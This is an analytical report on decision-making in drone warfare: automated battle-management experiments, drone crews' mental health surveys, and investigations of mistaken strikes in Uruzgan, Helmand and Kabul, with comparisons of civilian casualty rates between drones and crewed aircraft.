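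The best-documented gain is in deliveries, where a wrong decision usually loses only the cargo. An operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for a group of cargo drones, and the operator takes manual control of each drone only in the last minutes. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that this helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. The ministry is promoting the technology, and deliveries also depend on the weather and the supply of drones, so the software may not account for the whole increase.

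Claims about attack swarms come mostly from their makers. The Ukrainian company Swarmer offers a system in which one operator uses a scout drone to find a target, and two bomber drones then attack it automatically. The Straits Times reports its first success in September 2025, while Swarmer's chief executive told AFP that the company's technology had been in combat since April 2024 (blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026)). Both may be true if the early use was simpler. The company says it has tested swarms of 25 drones. The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said in May 2026 that swarms were still in a test phase. The head of Fourth Law called swarms completely overrated, but his company makes competing drone software.

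Swarmer's three drones attack one target, so the operator makes one decision about whom to kill. This can be easier than controlling three separate drones and may leave more time to study the target. Another Ukrainian system, Pasika, sends drones to an area where they circle until the operator gives them targets. If each of five drones gets a different target, the operator has to make five decisions, perhaps quickly because the batteries are running down. A brigade operator praised Pasika for stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for single drones. Soldiers charging across open ground are easier to identify than a man in a village street, so this success is weak evidence of how many doubtful targets the operator could judge.

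Fighter pilots may soon face a similar problem while also flying their own aircraft. In October 2025 an American F-22 pilot directed a drone in flight from a tablet in the cockpit, according to General Atomics, the drone's maker. The demonstration involved only one drone and tested the connection more than the pilot. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025) examines how supervising several uncrewed aircraft affects a pilot's response to what is in view.

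### Software that writes the battle plan

The US Air Force has also tried to speed up battle management, the work of assigning aircraft, ships and missiles to tasks across a region. Its experiments are called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first brought officers and software developers together in Las Vegas in April 2025 to build prototypes, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

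In the second experiment, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The programs were about as accurate as humans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

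Six thousand solutions in an hour is one every 0.6 seconds, or about 300 for each problem. If 70% are valid, about 90 of each 300 are invalid. Extra options help only if someone can sort them, and an officer given this many would have to rely on the software to pick out a few.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, the best program produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met both criteria, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

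The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that 97% was the score of the best of several tools, and that the scenario involved several military services and was not typical of Air Force training. The people were therefore doing an unfamiliar job. Even so, the gap is large, and software plausibly plans better when the task is to reconcile fuel, timing, routes and risk.

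Fuel and timing are also the easiest parts of a plan to check. A plan with enough fuel and perfect timing can still send a missile to a house full of civilians if the list of targets was wrong before planning began. The published scores also compare people working alone with software working alone, whereas in use an officer would review the software's plans. About three of every 100 plans from the best program would be bad, and the experiment did not show how many of them an officer would stop.

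## What drone crews report about killing from a distance

Critics of armed drones often compare the crew's work to a video game. The best-known version comes from Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). Philip Alston, a law professor who then investigated unlawful killings for the UN, told the UN Human Rights Council that because drone operators work thousands of miles from the battlefield, entirely through screens and audio, "there is a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing". He gave no examples of this mentality. He then called on states to train operators who had never been in battle to respect the law of war.

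*Convenient Killing* (Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood, 2010), a briefing for the British peace group Fellowship of Reconciliation, claimed that distance lowers the threshold for attacking and that operators see "mere blips on a screen" instead of human beings. It suggested that this might be reason enough to ban armed drones. It drew on published sources, not interviews with crews.

The charge combines two claims: that crews feel little when they kill, and that they therefore fire too readily. Crews' accounts are good evidence about the first claim but weak evidence about the second. They also don't address Alston's main worry, that policymakers and commanders would stretch the rules on who may be killed because drones put none of their own forces at risk. Crews may have no say in those rules, however much remorse they feel.

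### What crews say in interviews

Joseph Campo, a lieutenant colonel at US Air Force headquarters, spent a year studying Predator and Reaper crews. All the pilots told him the job was not like a game, and about 74% reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The proportion was similar regardless of their previous job or whether they had deployed to a war before. Alston had worried most about operators with no experience of battle, but they seem to have reacted about as often as the others. However, an "emotional reaction" could include excitement as well as horror.

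C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that Campo also found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but did not, because they thought that the situation did not call for a strike or that a strike would do too much collateral damage. These cases are better evidence of how crews behave than any report of feelings. But permission to fire is not an order, so they don't show that crews would disobey one, and calculating how often crews held fire would also require the number of strikes that went ahead. The crews also described these cases themselves, and people remember their good decisions more readily than the shots they should not have taken.

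In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, the British researcher Lee (2019) quotes a crew member who had killed from both a conventional aircraft and a Reaper. In both, the crew member felt the same dry mouth, tense muscles and nausea. Another told Lee that they did not take life easily but felt secure in believing that killing an insurgent might save an allied soldier. Strong feelings can therefore lead crews to strike as well as to hold back. A crew that hears frightened soldiers calling for help over the radio may fire sooner because it cares about them.

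The French armed forces base their Reaper crews in the war zone. When Jeangène Vilmer described their work in *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), they were at Niamey in Niger. One former fighter pilot told him that the responsibility weighed more heavily when flying a drone. A fighter pilot usually drops a bomb on a target that others have chosen, then leaves. A drone crew searches for suspicious people, decides that someone is an enemy, follows and kills that person, and then inspects the result.

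Four people sit together in a French Reaper cockpit: the pilot, the sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst. The squadron's commander said that if one of them is too much in "videogame mode", another will point out the women and children. The commander thus accepts that a crew member can slip into that state of mind, and relies on colleagues to correct it. American crews split these four roles across three places. French officers believe that this separation causes errors, but Jeangène Vilmer gives no error rates for either arrangement.

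He had been in contact with French crews since 2013, but he quotes only interviews with four serving members of one squadron, held on a single day in July 2020, when France had been using armed drones for only about seven months. All four had good reason to defend their work. He also disputes the idea that distance makes killing easier, pointing out that killers in Rwanda used machetes and that US Marines shot 24 civilians at close range in Haditha, Iraq, in 2005. These cases show that closeness does not reliably prevent killing, but distance could still make it easier.

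*On Killing Remotely* (2021), by the retired US Marine officer Wayne Phelps, applies Grossman's questions to drone crews and also relies largely on what they report. Like the other interview research, it describes well what the work can feel like but is a poor guide to how common each experience is. People who feel nothing may not volunteer to be interviewed, and those who left the service in distress may be hard to find.

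### Surveys of crews' mental health

Surveys reach more people, and most of them screen for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and remain constantly on edge. The largest American survey, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), covered 1,084 people who worked on Predators and Reapers from bases in the United States. Respondents rated 17 symptoms over the past month on a standard checklist, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

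To meet the symptom criteria, a person had to report at least one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of being on edge, all of at least moderate severity. Of the 1,084 people, 47 (4.3%) met the criteria. Only 17 (1.6%) had a total score of 50 or more, the usual threshold for high risk. Diagnosing any of them would take a clinical interview.

The same research group had earlier surveyed 670 operators. Its later paper, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered only people who had seen at least one traumatic event live. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress symptoms* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) comes from the Israeli armed forces, and *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) comes from the US armed forces.

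| Study | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier US Air Force survey (2012) | 670 operators, 39% response | Checklist score of 50 or more | 5% |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 operators, 49% response | Checklist, symptom criteria | 4.3% |
| *Combat and operational risk factors* | 715 operators exposed to trauma | Newer symptom criteria | 6.15% |
| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | Depression, anxiety and trauma questionnaires | Average depression and anxiety below clinical thresholds |
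| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 US Army operators, from records | PTSD diagnosis | 3.26%, against 6.87% of other soldiers |

About 1,130 people did not answer the 2014 survey. The true rate was about 2.1% if none of them met the criteria, and about 6.5% if they met the criteria twice as often as those who replied. The special operations command had the lowest response rate, at 27%.

People who did reply may have hidden symptoms. Their commanders had emailed them the invitation, and they could complete the survey at their workstations. It was anonymous, but Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that some operators may not have believed this. Aircrew can also lose their flying duties because of a mental health problem. Medical records showed PTSD in less than 1% of Air Force drone pilots, far below the survey's 4.3%. People who never sought help probably account for some of that gap.

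How drone crews' mental health compares with that of pilots of manned aircraft depends on the measure. *Drone Personnel* (2017) describes a survey in which 5% of drone crews and 1% of pilots of manned aircraft were at high risk of PTSD. It also describes a study of 709 drone pilots' records, in which one in 12 had a mental health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011. The rate was not significantly different for pilots of manned aircraft.

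In Israel, Gal and colleagues offered questionnaires to every operator in the air force's drone squadrons, but they do not report how many people that was, so the response rate is unknown. Average scores were below the thresholds for depression (4.8 against 8) and anxiety (33 against 38), but nine of the 41 operators reported mild depression. Operators with more than three years' service had higher scores for depression and stress. That finding is fragile, because the researchers made 50 comparisons and four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers also worked for the Israeli armed forces, and they note that volunteers from such a small community may have feared exposure.

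Jeangène Vilmer cites PTSD among crews as a sign that they are not emotionally disconnected. PTSD does show this for those who have it, but more than nine in ten respondents in these surveys did not meet the criteria. The other crew members could care and cope well, or they could care very little.

### The 8.2% figure

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, reports that the US Army study found that 8.2% of drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. The original article, by Nelson and colleagues, does not contain this figure. They examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014 and followed each for about two and a half years on average. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 93 of the 2,856 drone operators (3.26%). After adjustment for age, deployment and other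 differences, operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34% lower than other soldiers'.

Xue and colleagues compared their 8.2% with a rate of 10 to 18% for deployed combat troops. Even with the correct figure, the groups are too different to compare directly, because about 42% of the Army's drone operators had never been on a combat deployment, while all the combat troops had. The original comparison was with all other enlisted soldiers, about 39% of whom had never deployed either.

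The review also cites the Army study by Nelson and colleagues to support its claim that operators who carry out strikes suffer more than those who only watch. But the study put all drone operators in one category, so its results can't show this. Many of the operators may never have killed anyone, since the Army uses its drones largely for reconnaissance, although its Gray Eagle carries missiles.

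The low rate has several possible explanations. The Army may select resilient people, or operators may play down their symptoms to stay on duty. Operators were also 35% less likely than other soldiers to take a PTSD screening test, so doctors had fewer chances to find the disorder. Nelson and colleagues also consider Alston's PlayStation charge a plausible explanation, because repeated killing on a screen might gradually lose its emotional impact.

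### Seeing the dead and knowing the living

Researchers suspect several causes of distress among drone crews, and most crews experience more than one of them. The most obvious is that they see people die in detail. After the pilot releases a weapon, the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and both watch the video (Campo, 2015). They may then have to zoom in and count the bodies. *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators* (Sanderlin) reports that 88% of one group of operators had seen targets die on live video. A French Mirage jet pilot, by contrast, said that people on the ground were only little black dots.

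One American crew member told Campo that his heart started pounding when he zoomed in on a man his crew had killed. He couldn't talk to his wife that night. Four days later he began thinking about a child who would grow up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help. Seeing the body was only part of the cause of his distress, which grew as he thought about what the death meant.

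The 2019 American survey supports the same conclusion. Operators were more likely to meet the PTSD criteria if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, or if they felt partly responsible for such a death, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). But PTSD may also lead people to remember more deaths or blame themselves more, and a single survey can't show which came first.

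French crews try to limit what they see. An image operator said they zoom out when a scene is too difficult. A colleague found the work slightly easier after France armed its drones, because the blast and smoke of a bomb hide the bodies. Before that, the crews filmed helicopters firing bullets and saw more. Zooming out may protect the crew, but it could also cause the damage assessment to miss a wounded child.

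Coeckelbergh thinks long observation can create empathy. This empathy may also make a death harder for crews to bear. Crews can follow one man for weeks and learn when he does his laundry and who his friends are. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson calls this "remote intimacy", and *The Distance Paradox*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, discusses its possible effects on Reaper crews. The evidence for these effects is almost entirely testimony. A survey could separate the effect of familiarity from that of seeing a death by comparing crews' reactions to strikes on men they had watched for weeks with their reactions to strikes that ground troops had requested minutes earlier.

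### Shift work and going home

Tiredness may explain much of the distress that people attribute to killing. An earlier survey of 296 American operators found that 14 to 26% had high levels of exhaustion. In the 2014 survey, about a third of respondents had at least moderate trouble sleeping. Trouble sleeping, irritability and poor concentration are among the 17 symptoms on the PTSD checklist, and night shifts can cause all three. Shift work can therefore raise a person's score without any trauma, although meeting the full criteria also requires reliving a stressful military experience.

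Chappelle and colleagues found that people who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked fewer. People who had spent more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely to do so. After adjustment for all the other factors, both ratios fell below 1.8 and could be due to chance. Long hours could do harm through more time spent watching a war as well as through fatigue. Crews who changed shifts every 60 days met the criteria less often than crews who never rotated, which contradicts the fatigue explanation.

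Poor sleep may impair crews' decisions more than PTSD does. It affects many more people and impairs attention, memory and reasoning, and these crews already have to stay alert for hours while very little happens. None of these surveys linked tiredness to mistakes in identifying targets, but an air force could look for a connection by comparing its duty rosters with its reviews of strikes.

Many American crews also go home after every shift, so they may kill someone in the morning and collect their children from school in the afternoon. Lee quotes a sensor operator who, within eighteen hours of getting home, was back at work watching a captive being beheaded, unable to stop it. French crews live on their base in Africa, where they have no family duties between flights. One pilot said that living there leaves no ambiguity about being at war.

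Pilots of crewed aircraft can also feel the jolt between war and home. During the Kosovo war in 1999, French fighter pilots flew from a base near Venice. One of them recalled eating pizza with friends the day before a strike, and said that family visits were a disaster for both the families and the pilots. To measure the effect of going home, researchers would need to compare crews with similar missions, hours and numbers of strikes who live in different places. Comparing French and American crews would not be enough, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

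The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of PTSD, burnout and moral injury among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A crew member can suffer it after a lawful and careful strike, and a careless crew member may not suffer it at all, so the number of cases doesn't measure how well crews make decisions.

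### Operators whom the enemy hunts

Most military drones have a short range, so their operators work on or near the battlefield. In Ukraine, pilots of small explosive first-person-view (FPV) drones wear goggles that show the view from the drone's nose. The pilot may see a soldier's face in the last seconds of the flight. Both armies hunt these pilots, who may die if the enemy traces their radio signal. An FPV pilot therefore has neither the emotional distance that Alston feared nor the safety on which Strawser based his argument for restraint.

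Surveys of Reaper crews are a poor guide to FPV pilots. Sanderlin notes that drone operators in the field face all the stress of combat as well as that of flying the aircraft, usually with less training than the pilots of larger drones. Xue and colleagues report that 21.5% of combat-exposed Ukrainian personnel had complex PTSD, a severe form that also affects people's self-image and relationships. That figure is not specific to FPV pilots, and the review's mistake about the US Army study is a reason to check the figure before relying on it.

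Researchers could compare FPV pilots with infantry on the same stretch of front. Both groups are in danger, but only the pilots do most of their killing through a screen, so this would better isolate the screen's effect than comparing Reaper crews with returning troops. The study would need to cover decisions as well as symptoms, because a pilot who hears an enemy drone overhead has a strong reason to finish the flight quickly, even when the person on the screen may be trying to surrender.

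## Investigations of mistaken strikes guided by drone video

After a mistaken strike, investigators can obtain the video, radio recordings and typed messages from the hours before anyone knew it was a mistake, whereas surveys and interviews rely on what drone crews remember. Militaries publish very little of this material. The fullest published record is of a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, when American helicopters destroyed three vehicles that a Predator crew had watched for more than three and a half hours. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the crew's conversation, obtained through a freedom of information request, in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls the Uruzgan documents the only public record of an armed drone crew during a live operation.

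### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

That night a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, heading south. At 4:55 a.m. the team's air controller, who directed aircraft for the ground commander, replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage". Only the vehicles' location linked them to the intercepted messages. The people inside were civilians travelling together for safety. Most were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted.

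The gunship's crew could not make out any weapons, so the controller asked a Predator crew in Nevada to look for them. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published by Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory used the military's investigation file to work out who could see and hear what.

| | Drone video | Typed chat with the image analysts | Radio contact with the ground team |
|---|---|---|---|
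| Predator crew, Nevada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image analysts, Florida | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special Forces command post, Kandahar | Yes | Yes | Intermittent |
| Ground commander and air controller, Khod | No | No | Yes |

The image analysts' job was to examine the video and tell the Predator crew what was in it. The ground commander learned what the analysts had seen only if the crew passed it on.

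### From two children to one adolescent

Much of the dispute between the crew and the analysts concerned children.

| Time | Image analysts, by chat | Predator pilot, by radio to the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 to 5:38 | At least one child near an SUV, then two children | Two "possible" children |
| 5:40 to 5:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields" |
| From 7:38 | Agreed that the children were adolescents, then reported only one | Two possible children, then early teens, then one adolescent |

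The pilot told investigators that he called a sighting "possible" when his own crew was unsure of it. An intelligence sergeant later said that the analysts had always used the word themselves, but none of the messages he read out to investigators contained it. When the first report of a child came in, the sensor operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not a rifle. The report of human shields was based on a scuffle the crew thought they saw beside the pickup truck, and they did not check it with the analysts.

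The air controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, which suggests their age could have mattered. The sensor operator guessed about 12, and the pilot reported "early teens" before the analysts had agreed. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The ground commander later said that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12. A firm report of two children might therefore not have stopped the strike, though it probably would have been harder to justify if the report had said they were small.

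A military lawyer who watched the same video in Kandahar concluded instead that if the analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young.

### Attacking or leaving

Shortly before 7:00, two F-15E jets flew loudly over the vehicles, although the ground commander had asked for helicopters and wanted them out of earshot. The vehicles turned west. The air controller thought they were either moving round to attack his team from the side or trying to avoid a fight. At 7:10 the analysts typed that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The Predator crew's intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. Nobody passed the analysts' view to the controller.

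The pilot later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, thought a conservative call meant not firing. In signal detection terms, the pilot had set a low threshold for calling the vehicles a threat. Being safe himself did not make him more cautious about attacking, because he was thinking about other people in danger.

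In Kandahar, a duty officer with three weeks in the post watched the video through the night without waking any of his three senior officers. When his replacement arrived at 7:35, he sent for the military lawyer, who asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured 12.8 km. The lawyer saw no hostile act or intent and recommended a show of force. The command post then decided to send Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know about the plan.

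A colonel at the higher headquarters in Bagram wanted a strike because he believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod. Investigators pointed out to him that he had missed a symbol in the corner of the video showing the vehicles' direction of travel. The ground commander thought the vehicles would reach the troops in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer in Kandahar thought 35 to 45 minutes, and a helicopter pilot thought about three hours.

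New intercepts then convinced the ground commander that the vehicles were helping to surround him, and he cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack. The helicopter crews had no access to the drone video. They had taken off believing that the team was already in a firefight, and one of them had mentioned trucks with "heavy weapons" over the radio, though the Predator crew had never found any. At about 8:46 the helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The crews stopped firing when they saw the bright clothing of women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*.

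Village elders named 23 dead, while the military's investigators counted 15 or 16. Twelve people survived with injuries. One member of the investigating team said that the vehicles were about 5.5 km from Khod when the AC-130 crew first saw them and 15 km away when the missiles hit. Holder puts the second distance at 21 km, but by either figure the supposed attackers had been moving away from Khod.

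### What the general blamed

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army investigation, criticised both the drone crew and the command posts. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he found that the crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". He also found that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation and that the ground commander had no clear idea who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He praised the commander's patience in waiting several hours, but described him as "overly tasked" because he had so little support.

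McHale concluded that the strike was within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of a directive meant to protect civilians. Four officers received formal reprimands and two milder admonishments. The US Air Force (2010) responded by stressing failures in both ground and air units. A later Air Force review defended the pilot on the grounds that he had only reported the vehicles' positions and left the ground commander to interpret them. That defence is weak because the commander did not know that trained analysts thought the vehicles were leaving.

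### Was it information overload?

A year later, ClearanceJobs (2011) reported that the military blamed the strike on information overload, although the article wrongly said that a drone operator carried out the attack. It also quoted a regretful comment that the deaths could have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

The record gives the overload explanation only limited support. The Predator crew followed one group of vehicles for hours, and the most important messages from Florida were a few words long. The intelligence coordinator read those messages aloud or answered them, and the crew argued about the children for several minutes. If overload had been the main problem, the crew should have missed the messages or read them too late. The workload models described earlier concern people who run out of time or attention, but this crew had time and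 used it to dispute the warnings.

Overload better explains the ground commander's actions. He was directing searches in which his troops detained 70 men, listening to reports of intercepted messages and worrying about a second Taliban group to the south, so he had little time to question the crew's account. The command post could have given him the better summary he needed, and it was not under the same pressure. Its duty officer usually followed eight to ten operations, but this was the main one that night, and he told investigators that he "just monitored and saw what happened".

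The crew's expectations explain much more of what they did. The air controller had called the vehicles bad before the Predator arrived, and the crew interpreted almost everything afterwards to fit that belief. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the sensor operator took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When he noticed cold spots on the men's chests and no weapons, the pilot suggested they were hiding weapons under their clothes.

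This is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The initial belief wasn't foolish, since insurgents really did seem to be gathering nearby. The error was in treating both the presence and the absence of weapons as signs of guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew was 80% sure the group was hostile, and that a long search finds no heavy weapon in half of hostile groups and in 95% of civilian ones. After finding none, the crew should be

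0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 68% sure.

A single fruitless search should have made the crew less suspicious of the passengers, although it was not enough to clear them. Civilians in the farmhouse survey also tended to assume that unidentified people were enemies, so people can have this habit without using a drone or having a military career.

In a related explanation, Holder argues that because the Predator crew's task was to find weapons that would make a strike permissible, its members asked whether the evidence met the rules and never seriously asked who the passengers were. This fits the controller's first remark and the later bargaining over the children's ages. However, the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of expectation, because people who are sure they are looking at insurgents will naturally ask whether they may shoot.

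The military lawyer and the analysts saw the same video and had doubts, so viewers did not have to conclude that it showed insurgents. But expectation also influenced the analysts, who reported weapons that did not exist, and their chief also found the prayers suspicious. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, she was a civilian contractor. This may have made it easier for a military crew to override her, though nothing in the transcript proves it.

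The crew's expectations shaped how they read the video. Poor reporting kept the analysts' contrary view from the ground commander, and weak command posts failed to notice or correct the omission in time. Information overload probably made the commander more dependent on the crew's account, but it was a secondary cause.

Physical distance explains little here, because the controller was a few miles from the vehicles and was as certain as anyone in Nevada. Hours of observation did not make the crew more sympathetic, contrary to what Coeckelbergh's idea of "empathic bridging" would suggest. As the vehicles forded a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown.

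### Eight minutes in Helmand

A little over a year later, another analyst's doubt failed to reach a drone pilot, this time during a firefight. On the morning of 6 April 2011, insurgents ambushed a Marine platoon in the Upper Sangin Valley, Helmand province. A Predator missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith, 26, and Benjamin Rast, a 23-year-old Navy medic serving with the platoon. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the strike from interviews and a 381-page Pentagon investigation by Marine colonel Randy Newman.

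The pilot was in Nevada, his mission intelligence coordinator was in California, and an analyst in Indiana watched the video. Marine officers at a patrol base 12 miles from the firefight decided whether to fire. The platoon's lieutenant told them his men were on the road or within 50 yards of it. Some of the men, including Smith and Rast, were more than 200 yards away in a poppy field.

At 8:41 the pilot saw muzzle flashes beside three figures lying in the field and took the figures for insurgents. The analyst saw the same flashes and typed that there were three friendly people in view and that they were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He almost immediately withdrew the identification, writing "disregard", then "not friendlies", then that he could not tell who they were, but he remained certain about the direction of fire.

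In California, the coordinator and a trainee thought the figures were firing east, towards the road. The trainee asked the analyst to check again but did not tell the pilot about the disagreement. The analyst couldn't hear the radio traffic, so he did not know a strike was imminent. The Marines authorised it at 8:49. While the missile was in flight, a corporal on the ground found the target on his map and shouted that it was the wrong building.

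Newman put much of the blame on the lieutenant for losing track of his men, and on two sergeants for reporting wrong positions. He said the analysts should have pressed their concerns harder, but found nobody guilty of negligence. The analysts replied that their training told them not to interfere when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. The battalion had also recently changed its procedures to keep analysts' comments from delaying strikes. It is hard to put much blame on the analysts for being too quiet if they followed their training and the battalion wanted fewer comments.

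It is uncertain whether passing on the doubt would have saved the two men. After the analyst corrected himself, his message was that unidentified people were shooting in an unexpected direction. That should have been enough to make the pilot look again, but he had already seen the flashes and misread them. When the pilot later watched the recording, he could not understand how he had seen "exactly the opposite" at the controls.

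In Uruzgan the crew had hours, whereas in Helmand only eight minutes passed between the flashes and the authorisation. In both cases the person who received the analysts' messages disagreed with them and kept the disagreement from the people deciding whether to fire. More time would not have prevented this. Requiring every unresolved disagreement to go to the person authorising the strike might have, but it would also have delayed help to troops under fire.

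### The wrong car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military had targeted a car that it believed was carrying a bomb to the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack.

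The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike. His full report is classified, but a one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. Observers had followed the car for eight hours and interpreted its movements and those of the people around it as preparations for an attack. Said found no violation of the law of war.

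American forces had been looking for a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Afghanistan. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, Said told reporters that they never tracked the Corolla that intelligence had warned about. Eight hours of surveillance could not correct this mistake, because watching the wrong man gave them more ordinary actions to misinterpret, such as picking up a laptop bag. In the same article, the political scientist Micah Zenko says that warnings of another bomb had primed everyone to see one and that time pressure encouraged shortcuts.

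Said also told reporters that the video showed a child in the target area two minutes before launch, although a viewer would have had to be looking for one. Two minutes is enough time to cancel a launch. In his written summary, he wrote only that the assessment of who was in the area was inaccurate. The Pentagon released footage of the attack in January 2022, after a freedom of information lawsuit by the New York Times, but viewers who already know about the child cannot easily judge how noticeable the child was that day.

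Said's recommendations included measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike and a review of how crews check for civilians. The obvious measure against the bias is to assign one person to argue that the target is innocent. The Uruzgan case suggests that this person would also need to be able to speak directly to whoever authorises the strike.

### Do drones harm civilians more often than crewed aircraft?

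None of these cases shows whether drones are more dangerous to civilians than other aircraft. The best-known comparison is by Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, a military research organisation now called CNA. He examined military data from Afghanistan covering mid-2010 to mid-2011, Common Dreams (2013) reports. According to CNA, drone attacks were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft. The data were classified, according to Airwars, so outsiders cannot check his calculations.

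This does not mean that drones caused ten times as many casualties. In an explanation that appears in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis says that when an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft. He also limits the ratio to that place and period. Drones released only 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010, or 5.4%. If the number of weapons per attack was similar, drones would have accounted for about

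(0.054 × 10) / (0.054 × 10 + 0.946) = 36%

of the attacks that harmed civilians, and crewed aircraft for the remaining 64%.

Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, attribute the difference to the whole process of an attack, including planning and training, rather than to the aircraft itself. They report that misidentification caused most incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan and use Uruzgan as an example. Their figures for US drone strikes in Pakistan support their explanation. Using data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, they calculate that 64% of strikes killed civilians before 2008, 34% in 2008 and 2009, and about 13% from 2010 to 2013. Drones carried out the strikes throughout, so something else must have changed, although it could have been the choice of targets as well as the quality of the process.

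Different missions could also explain part of the tenfold ratio. If drones more often attacked people in villages while jets supported troops in open country, drones would harm civilians more often even if the crews were equally careful. Drone crews who keep watching after a strike may also record casualties that jet crews miss because they have left. Lewis may have allowed for such differences, but the public summaries do not show whether he did.

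Counting strikes by the type of aircraft that fired would also understate the harm from errors in drone surveillance. In Uruzgan, helicopters fired the missiles, so the strike would be counted under crewed aircraft, even though everyone relied on a drone crew's reports.

Later comparisons of drones with crewed aircraft disagree. In 2016 Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that drone strikes were about thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as strikes by crewed aircraft. Critics in Just Security and, at greater length, in E-International Relations found serious faults in the calculation. Zenko and Wolf had compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with individual bombs and missiles in Iraq and Syria, although one drone strike can involve several missiles. They had also relied on the Pentagon's very low casualty figures for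 Iraq and Syria. At the time, the Pentagon acknowledged 55 civilian casualties from coalition air strikes there, while the monitoring group Airwars reported 1,595.

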